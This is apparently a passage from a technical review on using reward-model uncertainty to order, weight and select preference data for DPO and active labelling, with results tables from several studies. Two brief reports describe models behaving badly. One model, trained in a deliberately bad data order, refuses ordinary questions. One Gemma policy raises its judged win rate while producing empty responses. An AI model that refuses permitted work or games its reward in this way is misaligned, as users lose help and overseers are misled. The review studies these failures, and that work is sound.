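Most of the experiments rely on a score called Balanced Entropy, which Woo (2021), in *Active Learning in Bayesian Neural Networks with Balanced Entropy Learning Principle*, had proposed for choosing which examples to label. Let p be the predicted probability that the chosen response is better. Lee and colleagues treat the reward margin as normally distributed, with a mean and σ that come from the dropout passes, and p then has a distribution of its own. The score is

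balanced entropy = (remaining + total) / (total + log 2)

U = exp(balanced entropy).

- *Total* is the entropy of the average p. It is the same total that splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts.
- *Remaining* is the doubt about p that one more label would leave. Bayes' rule gives an updated distribution of p for each of the two possible labels, and the score averages the differential entropies of these distributions, weighted by how likely each label is. Differential entropy is the version of entropy for continuous quantities. It is 0 if p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and becomes more negative as p narrows to a small range.
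- *Log 2*, the largest possible *total*, keeps the denominator away from zero.

The formula is easier to interpret after one more step. A new label removes, on average, exactly the epistemic part of the uncertainty, so *remaining* equals the current differential entropy of p minus the epistemic part. The epistemic part then cancels in the numerator, leaving

balanced entropy = (differential entropy of p + aleatoric) / (total + log 2).

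U is therefore high when the dropout passes spread p over a wide range and when the predictions are near 50%. Here it is for four invented pairs:

| Mean margin | σ of the margin | Aleatoric (nats) | Epistemic (nats) | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Lee and colleagues give the upper limit of U as e, or 2.72, but by their formula it can't exceed √e, or 1.65, because neither differential entropy can be above 0. The limit determines how little weight a doubtful pair can get.

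On Anthropic-Helpful, U had a correlation of 0.84 with aleatoric uncertainty and 0.72 with epistemic uncertainty. The reward model was less accurate where U was high. But three pairs in the paper's appendix show that a single number leaves out a lot of information.

In one pair, the chosen response to a user's thanks is "You're welcome!" and the rejected one is "You are welcome." The pair's U is 0.74. In another pair, the responses give different replies to a user who doubts that the US Department of Homeland Security is racist. Lee and colleagues consider this pair informative, but its U is 0.75, and the aleatoric and epistemic parts of U are also almost the same for both pairs.

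In the remaining pair, a user asks why the assistant was so rude about a sugar-free cake. The chosen response is another insult, and the rejected one apologises and suggests sweeteners. The reward model gives the chosen response a 0.5% chance of being better, and U is 0.0005. Lee and colleagues say this label is probably wrong. Swapping the two responses doesn't change U, so U is just as low when the reward model's confident prediction contradicts the label as when it matches.

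### Changing the order of the pairs

To test ordering, Lee and colleagues sorted the pairs by epistemic uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty or Balanced Entropy, in rising or falling order, and ran DPO on them for one epoch. They kept the learning rate constant, because the usual decay would have given later pairs less influence.

They first fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and then ran DPO on Dolly. They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples, and ran DPO on Anthropic-Helpful. GPT-4 then graded each model's 160 answers on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions with one follow-up each:

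| Order of the pairs | 7B, Dolly | 13B, Dolly | 7B, Anthropic-Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 5.59 | 6.24 | 5.55 |
| Random | 5.73 | 6.23 | 5.76 |
| Rising epistemic | 5.84 | 6.48 | 5.79 |
| Falling epistemic | 5.93 | 6.21 | 5.64 |
| Rising aleatoric | 5.76 | 6.24 | 5.78 |
| Falling aleatoric | 5.74 | 6.60 | 5.69 |
| Rising Balanced Entropy | 5.55 | 6.29 | 5.82 |
| Falling Balanced Entropy | 6.12 | 6.48 | 5.93 |

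GPT-4 also compared each model's answers with those of the same model before DPO, on MT-Bench and on Vicuna-Bench, a set of 80 single-turn questions. The score is (2 × wins + draws) / questions × 100, so 100 is parity and 200 would mean winning every question. The table gives MT-Bench first, then Vicuna-Bench:

| Order of the pairs | 7B, Dolly | 13B, Dolly | 7B, Anthropic-Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
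| Random | 117.5 / 146.3 | 110.6 / 122.5 | 123.8 / 146.3 |
| Rising epistemic | 120.6 / 156.3 | 136.9 / 126.3 | 126.9 / 151.3 |
| Falling epistemic | 105.0 / 128.8 | 122.5 / 137.5 | 114.4 / 105.0 |
| Rising aleatoric | 138.1 / 160.0 | 125.6 / 136.3 | 131.9 / 152.5 |
| Falling aleatoric | 110.0 / 117.5 | 135.0 / 138.8 | 124.4 / 133.8 |
| Rising Balanced Entropy | 111.9 / 147.5 | 116.9 / 151.3 | 131.3 / 135.0 |
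| Falling Balanced Entropy | 125.0 / 128.8 | 128.8 / 140.0 | 123.1 / 125.0 |

The best training order depends on the model, the data and the evaluation measure. For the 7B model on Dolly, training in order of falling Balanced Entropy raised the MT-Bench grade from 5.73 to 6.12, equivalent to one extra point on 62 of the 160 answers. But the same model did worse than the model trained in random order in the Vicuna-Bench comparisons. For the 13B model, the best order was falling aleatoric uncertainty by MT-Bench grade, rising epistemic uncertainty in the MT-Bench comparisons and rising Balanced Entropy in the Vicuna-Bench comparisons.

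Some orders beat random order more consistently than others. Rising aleatoric and rising epistemic uncertainty did so on all nine measures, and falling Balanced Entropy had a higher MT-Bench grade in all three settings. However, Lee and colleagues report no repeat runs with different seeds. If a setting's one random-order run happened to turn out badly, every other order in that setting would look better than it is.

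Another reason for caution is that similar orders gave quite different results. On Anthropic-Helpful, U and aleatoric uncertainty have a correlation of 0.84, so sorting by either should put many of the same pairs near the start and end. Yet falling Balanced Entropy scored 5.93 and falling aleatoric uncertainty scored 5.69. That difference of 0.24 exceeds the gain of 0.17 over random order. The two most successful rules are also nearly opposite, since falling Balanced Entropy begins with the doubtful pairs and rising aleatoric uncertainty ends with them.

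Lee and colleagues ran another direct comparison using the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model. On Vicuna-Bench, the model trained on data in order of rising aleatoric uncertainty beat the one trained in random order on 31 questions, tied on 28 and lost on 21. If each model were equally likely to win any untied question, a split at least this uneven would occur about 21% of the time.

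They also built a deliberately bad order to show that ordering can matter. They trained first on pairs with a positive reward margin, from high to low Balanced Entropy, and then in random order on pairs with a negative margin, where the reward model scored the rejected response above the chosen one. The resulting model refused many ordinary questions. When asked for the area of a circle around a triangle, it replied that it wasn't sure how to calculate it. This is convincing evidence that order can do damage, but the harm probably came from finishing on badly labelled pairs without lowering the learning rate, so the result is little help in deciding how to order well-labelled pairs.

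Lee and colleagues decline to recommend a single order for all cases. They suggest the best order may depend on what the base model has already learned and how many labels are ambiguous or wrong.

### A later test with repeated runs

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested ordering with better controls, though they ordered pairs by difficulty and not by an uncertainty estimate. They measured difficulty in two ways:

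- The score gap is the difference between GPT-4's ratings of the two responses. Pairs with a small gap are harder.
- Prompt complexity is the spread in perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds a text, over ten responses sampled for the same prompt. On 500 prompts, it had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings of complexity.

They divided the pairs into a 3 × 3 grid and trained on the nine cells in turn, starting with simple prompts and clear preferences. As a control, they ran the same nine stages with pairs assigned at random. These are the average MT-Bench grades over five seeds:

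| Order of the pairs | Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | Qwen 2.5 7B, OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 8.15 | 7.68 |
| Random stages | 8.08 | 7.60 |
| Prompt complexity alone | 8.12 | 7.65 |
| Score gap alone | 8.28 | 7.82 |
| Both, with ties broken by complexity | 8.42 | 8.02 |
| Both, with ties broken by score gap | 8.48 | 7.98 |

The standard deviation between seeds was 0.04 to 0.08, so ordering by score gap clearly beat random stages. If the Samsung runs varied by the same amount, their gain of 0.39 from falling Balanced Entropy would be too large to dismiss as noise. But they probably varied more, because for the 7B model on Dolly, Lee and colleagues used a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁴ with batches of 8 pairs, whereas Li and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ with decay and batches of 64.

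Li and colleagues also conclude that the best way to break ties depends on the dataset, but the differences of 0.06 and 0.04 are about the size of the variation between seeds.

They also ran a blind human evaluation, which the Samsung study lacks. On 300 UltraFeedback prompts, annotators preferred the model trained with both measures in 51.7% of comparisons with the model ordered by score gap alone, and preferred the score-gap model in 32.3%. In comparisons with ordinary DPO, they preferred the model trained with both measures in 58.3% and ordinary DPO in 27.0%. The comparison with ordinary DPO doesn't isolate the effect of ordering, because the staged runs also replaced the reference policy whenever the policy had moved too far from it.

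Part of the benefit may have come from giving the hardest pairs less weight. Those pairs came last, so they received the smallest updates if the learning rate decayed across all nine stages. The random stages don't control for this. Training in the same order with a constant learning rate would, as would training in random order with a lower weight on each hard pair. Gao, Li and colleagues found that removing the hardest pairs helps more than ordering the others, which makes this explanation more plausible.

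Like an uncertainty-based filter, an uncertainty-based order has to outperform one based on a single reward model's margins. Lee and colleagues found that aleatoric uncertainty closely follows the reward margin, so ordering data from low to high aleatoric uncertainty is nearly the same as starting with the largest margins. Li and colleagues got almost the same result with gaps from an ordinary reward model (8.45) as with GPT-4's ratings (8.48).

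### Weighting pairs in the DPO loss

Uncertainty-aware DPO (UDPO) leaves the order alone and multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

weight = (e − U) / average of (e − U) over the dataset.

The average weight is 1. If a dataset contained the four invented pairs in equal numbers, the two with a mean margin of 0 would get weights of 0.94 and 0.64, and the two with a mean margin of 3 would get 1.24 and 1.17. U can't exceed 1.65, so e − U never falls below 1.07. The most certain pair in a dataset can therefore count at most about 2.5 times as much as the least certain, which makes UDPO a mild correction even for pairs where the reward model is as uncertain as possible.

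UDPO can also adjust weights in the wrong direction. In a dataset split evenly between pairs like the one about Homeland Security and pairs like the one about the cake, the Homeland Security pairs would get a weight of 0.84 and the cake pairs 1.16, even though Lee and colleagues think the cake pair is labelled wrongly. DPO already makes a large update on a pair that the policy ranks against its label, and UDPO would make the update on the cake pairs even larger. Lee and colleagues suggest that removing pairs with a negative reward margin could help, and this would remove the cake pairs.

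They compared UDPO with DPO on Pythia models. The scores below are again from comparisons with the model before preference training, with Vicuna-Bench first and MT-Bench second:

| Model and preference data | DPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, Anthropic-Helpful | 100.0 / 98.8 | 107.5 / 102.5 |
| 1.4B, Synthetic-GPT-J | 121.3 / 101.3 | 120.0 / 102.5 |
| 1.4B, OpenAI-Summarize | 105.0 / 99.4 | 115.0 / 99.4 |
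| 6.9B, Anthropic-Helpful | 103.8 / 104.4 | 111.3 / 105.6 |

UDPO did better in six of the eight comparisons, by an average of 6 points on Vicuna-Bench and 1.5 on MT-Bench. The MT-Bench differences come from very few questions. With the smaller model, 143 to 146 of the 160 individual comparisons were draws.

On Synthetic-GPT-J, where UDPO scored slightly lower on Vicuna-Bench, Lee and colleagues also compared the two methods directly. UDPO won 31 of the 80 questions, drew 32 and lost 17. They report no significance test, but by a sign test, which ignores the draws, two equally good methods would split the other 48 questions at least this unevenly about 6% of the time. The result is suggestive but could well be due to chance.

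Even a firmer result on this dataset would be weak evidence about the effect of uncertainty weighting. The reward model's average aleatoric uncertainty on Synthetic-GPT-J was only 0.005 nats, so U must have been close to zero and the weight close to 1 for nearly every pair, making UDPO almost the same as ordinary DPO. UDPO also used a constant learning rate after a short warm-up, while DPO used one that decayed. This difference in schedule is a more likely cause of any real difference in results than weights that hardly varied.

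DPO and UDPO used the same schedule for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, so this comparison best isolates the effect of the weights. In a single run on the 80 Vicuna-Bench questions, DPO won 28 and lost 25 against the model before preference training, while UDPO won 31 and lost 22.

Results with Llama 2 depend on the measure. On Vicuna-Bench, UDPO beat DPO in all six comparisons, which covered three settings with random order or rising aleatoric uncertainty. Its MT-Bench grades were no better overall:

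| Order and loss | 7B, Dolly | 13B, Dolly | 7B, Anthropic-Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, DPO | 5.73 | 6.23 | 5.76 |
| Random, UDPO | 5.89 | 6.16 | 5.74 |
| Rising aleatoric, DPO | 5.76 | 6.24 | 5.78 |
| Rising aleatoric, UDPO | 5.77 | 6.24 | 5.66 |

UDPO raised the grade twice, left it unchanged once and lowered it three times. In every setting, ordinary DPO with falling Balanced Entropy had a higher grade than any UDPO run. The DPO and UDPO runs may also differ in more than the schedule. The appendix describes Llama 2 DPO with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and batches of 8, but UDPO with 10⁻⁶ and batches of 64. If those values apply to the Llama runs, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the weights.

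GPT-4 judged every result and had also chosen the labels in the Dolly data. A policy that learned GPT-4's preferences from Dolly would score well whether or not people found it better at following instructions. Response length may also bias the results. Among 10,000 GPT-4 responses from the Open-Orca instruction dataset, Lee and colleagues found that the 500 with the lowest U were often long, because the reward model tends to score long responses higher. If this carries over to pairs, UDPO gives extra weight to those with a long chosen response. GPT-4 was told to ignore length when judging, but neither benchmark corrects for it as AlpacaEval 2 does. In at least one published example, about a medieval knight introducing himself at a banquet, UDPO's answer was shorter than DPO's and got a higher grade, so length can't account for every win.

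A better test would give DPO and UDPO identical settings and add a run with the same weights shuffled among the pairs. If shuffled weights worked as well, the reward model's uncertainty would not be responsible for the gain.

Later researchers have also used dropout to choose pairs. *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* estimates uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout to find reliable pairs among those that a policy and reward model produce during repeated rounds of training. This method filters machine-labelled data, so it doesn't test whether the Samsung weights help.

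### Weighting instruction data without comparisons

Lee and colleagues also applied their reward model to supervised fine-tuning, where each instruction has only one response. They built on C-RLFT, a method from the OpenChat developers that weights examples by source. A response from a strong model such as GPT-4 gets a weight of 1, and one from a weaker model such as GPT-3.5 gets 0.1. The prompt also labels the source, so that the policy can learn to imitate each type of source separately.

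Their version, Uncertainty-Conditioned Policy Optimization (UCPO), adds a small bonus for certainty:

loss = −(source weight + 0.1 × certainty) × log π(y | x, source), where the source weight is 1.0 or 0.1.

Certainty is 1 minus U, with U rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the dataset. The bonus can raise the weight of a weak-source example from 0.1 to 0.2, but that of an expert example only from 1.0 to 1.1. UCPO therefore mostly selects among the weaker model's responses. In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the same acronym for an unrelated method that trains language models to express their own uncertainty and so hallucinate less.

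Balanced Entropy needs two responses, so Lee and colleagues supplied the missing one by assuming that the rejected response was empty. U then measures how sure the reward model is that the response is better than saying nothing. The model should be sure of this for almost any fluent answer, including one that ignores half the instruction. An empty response is also an unusual input for a reward model trained on pairs of written answers, so its score may be arbitrary. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption introduces a bias, and they add certainty as a small bonus, whereas UDPO multiplies the whole loss by it.

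They compared UCPO directly with C-RLFT, so a score above 100 favours UCPO:

| Model and instruction data | Vicuna-Bench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, Open-Orca | 111.3 | 100.6 |
| Pythia 1.4B, Dolly | 111.3 | 101.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B, Open-Orca | 105.0 | 102.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B, Dolly | 113.8 | 105.0 |

All eight scores favour UCPO, so its results are more consistent than UDPO's. No single score is convincing, since the smallest p-value from a sign test is about 0.17. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model on Dolly, the printed counts of 32 wins, 21 draws and 27 losses give a Vicuna-Bench score of 106.3, not the published 113.8. The published score is correct if the printed draw and loss counts are swapped.

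UCPO also changes the balance between the two sources. The Open-Orca training set had 10,000 responses from GPT-4 and 100,000 from GPT-3.5, and C-RLFT gives each source a total weight of 10,000. If certainty averages 0.5, UCPO raises the totals to 10,500 for GPT-4 and 15,000 for GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5's share goes from 50% to 59%. Some of the improvement could come from giving more weight to the larger and more varied set of responses, regardless of their uncertainty. Adding 0.05 to every example's weight would produce the same shift without the reward model, so UCPO would need to outperform that baseline to show that using uncertainty helps.

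## Choosing which new comparisons to have labelled

A developer who can pay for new labels can use the reward model's uncertainty to choose which comparisons to have labelled. This approach, called active learning, aims to match the results of random selection with fewer labels. Published studies report label savings from none to about five sixths. They differ in the source of the candidate responses, the rule for picking pairs, and whether the labels trained a reward model or a policy.

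### The labelling loop

Most methods repeat five steps:

1. Generate candidates. One or more language models write several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. Score them. A reward model gives each response a mean score and an uncertainty u.
3. Select. A rule picks the prompts, the two responses to compare, or both.
4. Label. An annotator or a language-model judge says which response is better.
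5. Retrain. The reward model learns from all the labels so far, and the next batch begins.

Some developers skip the first step and choose from a fixed pool of responses. With DPO, the policy's implicit reward can replace the reward model's score, and the last step trains the policy itself. A batch usually has hundreds of pairs because annotators work in parallel and training is slow, although retraining after every label would keep the scores up to date. The first batch is close to random under any selection rule, because the model has not yet learned anything about the annotators' preferences.

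### Five rules and one choice

Suppose a prompt has three candidate responses, and an ensemble of four reward models scores them like this:

| Response | Scores from the four members | Mean | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.29 |
| C | 4, 3, −3, −3 | 0.25 | 3.77 |

The developer can afford one label and has three possible pairs:

| Pair | Margins from the four members | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Information gain (nats) |
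|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| A and C | −2, −1, 5, 5 | 1.75 | 3.77 | 0.42 |
| B and C | −3, −2, 4.5, 4.5 | 1.00 | 4.06 | 0.52 |

- The smallest-margin rule takes the pair whose mean margin is closest to zero, which is A and B. All four members give A a 62% to 73% chance of winning, so the label would say little about which member is right.
- The highest-epistemic-uncertainty rule takes the pair whose margin varies most between members, which is B and C.
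- Information gain is the epistemic part of the entropy. It also favours B and C, because two members are confident that C is better and the other two are confident that B is.
- Thompson sampling draws one member at random and treats its scores as correct. The double version draws twice and pairs the two favourites, drawing again if they are the same response. Two members rank C first and two rank A first, so the pair is A and C.
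- The upper-confidence-bound rule ranks responses by their mean plus a multiple of u. With a multiple of 1, C scores 4.02, A scores 2 and B scores 1.54, so the pair is again A and C.

A label on B and C would teach the reward model the most. Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds come from research on finding the best option in few trials, so they leave out B, which no member ranks first. The experiments show that it matters a great deal whether a developer wants to find the best response or to train a better model.

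### Label savings in the 2024 experiments

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, reversed the smallest-margin rule. They trained policies of about 800 million parameters with DPO, sampled two responses to each of a few thousand prompts, and had GPT-4 label the 128 pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. They reasoned that some of these confident rankings would be wrong, and that DPO makes its largest updates on pairs the policy ranks wrongly. The policy had in fact ranked many of the selected pairs wrongly.

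After each batch, the policy was retrained from its starting weights on all the labels so far. The procedure was repeated with nine random seeds. On film reviews, the policy's win rate against the starting model was 82% with 256 selected labels and 76% with 256 random ones. With 768 labels, the rates were 90% and 88%. On summaries of Reddit posts, the policy trained on labels chosen by the largest-gap rule had a 58% win rate against human-written summaries after 384 labels, while random choice gave 56% after 512. That suggests the rule needs at least a quarter fewer labels, although the 2-point difference is not much larger than its standard error of 1.6. Choosing prompts by the entropy of the policy's responses, a measure of how varied they are, made little difference on its own.

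Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, studied why selecting pairs by information gain had failed to beat random choice for Gleave and Irving. The rule assumes that the model is retrained after each label. When it is used to select a whole batch at once, it can choose many pairs that would give the model the same information. In their experiments, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch chosen this way were distinct.

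Their method adds a reward for diversity to the information gain:

selection score = information gain + weight × [log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d].

D(x) is twice the distance from prompt x to its kth nearest neighbour in the embedding space, so it is large in sparse regions. n(x) is the number of already chosen prompts within D(x)/2 of x, and d is the length of the embedding. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm, so each pick makes nearby prompts less attractive. The information gain stays fixed while the batch fills up, but the method updates n(x) after every pick, which takes very little computation.

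Melo and colleagues tested this on human comparisons of summaries, using small networks on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter model. Their method needed fewer labels than random selection to reach the same log-likelihood on held-out preferences: 33% fewer on Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles, which the model had not trained on. Selecting by information gain alone was no better than selecting at random on the Reddit data, even with a 140-billion-parameter base model.

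Part of that saving may be specific to the pool, which had about 93,000 pairs but only 14,000 distinct prompts, so random choice often selected several comparisons for the same prompt. A pool with one pair per prompt would have fewer duplicates to avoid. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the diversity term can also waste labels on nonsensical prompts whose embeddings lie far from all the others. They trained no policy, so they showed the saving only for the reward model.

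*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla and colleagues, 2024) used double Thompson sampling to choose among newly generated responses. It estimated uncertainty with an epistemic neural network, which can produce many plausible scores for one input. Melo and colleagues preferred a fixed pool because it let them use real human labels. Experiments on new responses usually rely on simulated annotators, so the reduction in labels they report depends partly on how realistic the simulation is.

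### Choosing pairs with a large difference in quality

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2026) is the widest comparison of selection rules so far. In it, 30 open models from 12 families answered each prompt in UltraFeedback. An ensemble of small heads scored the 30 responses, and a selection rule picked two of them. A large language model then rated both on a five-point scale for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the one with the higher average was labelled as preferred. The rules selected responses, not prompts, so every prompt got one comparison.

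Three of the rules, InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, came from research on finding the best option through pairwise comparisons. InfoMax selects the pair with the widest gap between the upper and lower bounds on its preference probability, which would be B and C in the earlier example. MaxMinLCB selects a response that does well even in the worst case and pairs it with its strongest rival.

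Melikidze and colleagues added two rules for finding pairs with a large difference in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) pairs the best response according to one random draw with the worst according to another. DeltaUCB takes the pair with the largest plausible gap, which is the upper bound for one response minus the lower bound for the other. In the example, that pair is A and C, with a gap of 2 − (−3.52) = 5.52.

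They used each resulting dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. IFEval tests whether the policy follows instructions that a program can check, and the average also includes a mathematics test, a truthfulness test and AlpacaEval 2. RewardBench 2 evaluates the reward model.

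| How the pairs were chosen | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of four policy tests | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +2.8 | +7.7 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax | +1.9 | +2.0 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +3.4 | +3.7 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | +1.7 | +2.7 | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| DRTS | +5.0 | +25.9 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | +2.5 | +28.1 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Judge's best and worst of all 30 | −1.6 | +28.9 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
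| Qwen 3 32B preferred to Qwen 3 0.6B, no judge | +4.7 | +31.6 | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.8 points on the policy tests or 2 points on RewardBench 2. By this standard, all three older rules led to worse policies than random choice. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found good responses, but they often paired two strong ones, which gives DPO a weak and noisy signal.

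DRTS and DeltaUCB did much better than random selection. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs beat policies trained on 60,000 random ones. This result is the basis for the claim that they match other methods with a sixth of the data. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on a full dataset chosen without active selection.

The gains in instruction following depend on the test. AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, accounts for more than half of DRTS's advantage over random choice in the four-test average. On IFEval, DRTS scored 2.2 points higher than random choice, while DeltaUCB did no better than random choice.

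It is also unclear how much the uncertainty estimate contributed. The judge's best-and-worst rule uses no uncertainty and produced nearly as good a policy as DRTS, though the judge had to rate 30 responses per prompt instead of 2. Pairing a large Qwen model with a small one used no labels and produced the best policy on average, though it made a poor dataset for reward models. The large quality gap between the paired responses seems to account for most of the benefit. To isolate the effect of u, a developer could compare DRTS with a rule that picks the responses with the highest and lowest mean scores.

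These figures count labels and leave out the compute needed to generate 30 responses to every prompt. The method therefore suits tasks where labels are expensive, such as those that need medical or legal experts.

### Random choice in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the policy keeps generating new responses and learning from labels on them, so all the candidates come from the policy itself. The selection method was close to Muldrew and colleagues' combined rule. It first keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, and then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. The paper compared this method with random selection, using the same number of labels and training steps for both.

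The policies had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and the labels came from three open reward models or from GPT-5 models. Each trained policy then competed with its starting model, with the same reward model or GPT-5 model judging. These are the average win rates on UltraFeedback prompts, with standard deviations over three seeds:

| Judge | Policy | Random | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
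| GPT-5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7% ± 0.1 | 49.0% ± 0.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.1% ± 2.7 | 51.6% ± 1.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.4% ± 1.3 | 49.1% ± 1.5 |
| DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 80.7% ± 2.0 | 43.9% ± 34.1 |
| DeBERTa | Qwen 3 1.7B | 74.3% ± 4.5 | 63.1% ± 3.7 |
| DeBERTa | Gemma 2B | 77.3% ± 3.5 | 62.1% ± 1.2 |
| Skywork | Llama 3.2 3B | 45.9% ± 25.8 | 53.4% ± 1.9 |
| Skywork | Qwen 3 1.7B | 42.6% ± 22.4 | 61.5% ± 7.0 |
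| Skywork | Gemma 2B | 53.0% ± 3.1 | 56.0% ± 10.5 |

With the GPT-5 judges, active selection was 4 to 7 points worse than random choice and produced a policy about as good as its starting model. When the helpfulness and harmlessness tests are included, random choice had the higher average in 17 of 27 settings.

The win rate can also rise while the policy gets worse. In one Gemma run trained on labels from a safety reward model, the win rate rose above 70% while the policy's responses became empty strings. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. On harmlessness prompts, random choice sometimes led to a collapse that active selection avoided. With Gemma and the same safety model, accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points under random choice, with a standard deviation of 15.9, and did not fall under active selection. But active selection did not always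 prevent a drop in accuracy. When Llama was trained on UltraFeedback with DeBERTa labels, accuracy fell by 9.4 points under active selection and rose by 1.1 under random choice.

Each cycle of selection and training also took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as with random choice. That is a serious drawback when a reward model provides the labels almost for free, but it may be minor when experts provide them.

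Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, which used neither an ensemble nor any other estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Choosing comparisons by information gain, or with a rule that enforces diversity, might therefore still work. However, InfoMax, which uses an ensemble, also did worse than random choice for DPO in the ETH experiments.

### Labels combined with self-labelled data

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent gains over random choice on mathematics and physics questions. Its uncertainty estimate, self-consistency, needs no reward model. The policy answers a question eight times, and the share of responses that reach the same final answer measures how certain it is. A response with the most common answer is then labelled as preferred over one with the rarest answer.

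In each of four rounds, GPT-5 checks 300 of these pairs against reference answers. Some are the pairs with the lowest consistency. Others have high consistency but come from questions that are far, in the policy's embedding space, from any that GPT-5 has already confirmed. This second group is meant to catch confident errors, and more than 80% of its pairs turned out to be wrong in the last round. The remaining high-consistency pairs go into training unchecked. The policy also writes new questions modelled on those it answered correctly.

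Here is the accuracy of Llama 3 8B after four rounds:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 34.6% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Least certain preferences | 37.3% | 11.1% | 14.5% |
| Entropy and least certain preferences | 39.4% | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| CoAct, checked pairs only | 36.4% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Full CoAct | 43.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

With only the checked pairs, CoAct's selection beat random choice on two of the three tests but did worse than the combination of entropy and preference uncertainty on all three. The full method's lead therefore comes from the self-labelled pairs and new questions, which gave it more training data than the other methods for the same number of checked labels.

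The two simpler rules in the table still provide some evidence for active selection, especially on WebInstruct. With the stronger Qwen 3 4B, neither rule beat random choice on MATH, but both beat it by at least 7 points on WebInstruct. Xu and colleagues attribute these rules to Muldrew and colleagues, but describe selecting for low confidence, whereas the original rule selected for large gaps.

### Why the results differ

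The three 2026 studies changed several things at once:

| | ActiveUltraFeedback | CoAct | Random Is Hard to Beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the candidates | 30 different models | The current policy | The current policy |
| What the rule selected | Two responses for every prompt | Questions to check | Prompts, then pairs |
| Basis for selection | Separate ensemble | Agreement between final answers | Policy's entropy and implicit reward |
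| Most successful active method | Large quality gap | Uncertainty plus self-labelled data | None consistently |
| What the tests measured | Benchmarks and reward-model accuracy | Correct answers | Judge's preference and benchmarks |

The source of the candidates is probably the most important difference between ActiveUltraFeedback and the online DPO study. Thirty models of very different ability will usually produce both a good and a bad response, so a selection rule can find a real difference in quality. Several samples from one policy tend to be more alike, so any rule has less difference to find. Oh and colleagues similarly suggest that the policy's own responses are already informative enough for a random choice to work well.

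The quality of the scores may also matter. The ETH ensemble learned from the judge's labels and was built only to score responses, whereas the implicit reward is a by-product of policy training. The implicit reward is also a sum over tokens, so a large gap between two responses could reflect length more than quality.

Oh and colleagues also suggest that strong pretrained models leave little room for selection to help. CoAct offers some support. Qwen 3 was already 88% accurate on GSM8K, and after training on it the methods finished within 1.3 points of each other. But the choice of pairs made a large difference in ActiveUltraFeedback, where the policy was also a capable 8-billion-parameter model, so a strong starting model can't be the whole explanation.

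Muldrew and colleagues may have found a benefit because they used little data. They stopped at 768 labels, and their advantage on film reviews was already shrinking by then. This explanation does not fit the results of ActiveUltraFeedback, where the gaps between rules were still large at 60,000 pairs.

No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations. Running DRTS on several samples from one policy would test whether its results depend on a varied pool of responses. Running Oh and colleagues' rule on responses from 30 models would test whether their negative result comes from the rule or from the candidate responses.

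### Relabelling the policy's own responses

Active selection can also help repair a reward model after policy optimisation has exposed its weaknesses. In *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma policy with PPO, using the average score of three LoRA reward models. They saved the responses the policy produced during training and selected a quarter of them in two steps.

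First, they kept the half on which the three reward models disagreed most. Then they kept the half of those with the greatest influence, which estimates whether training on a response would move the policy in a useful direction:

influence = Σ learning rate × cosine(gradient on validation responses, update from this response).

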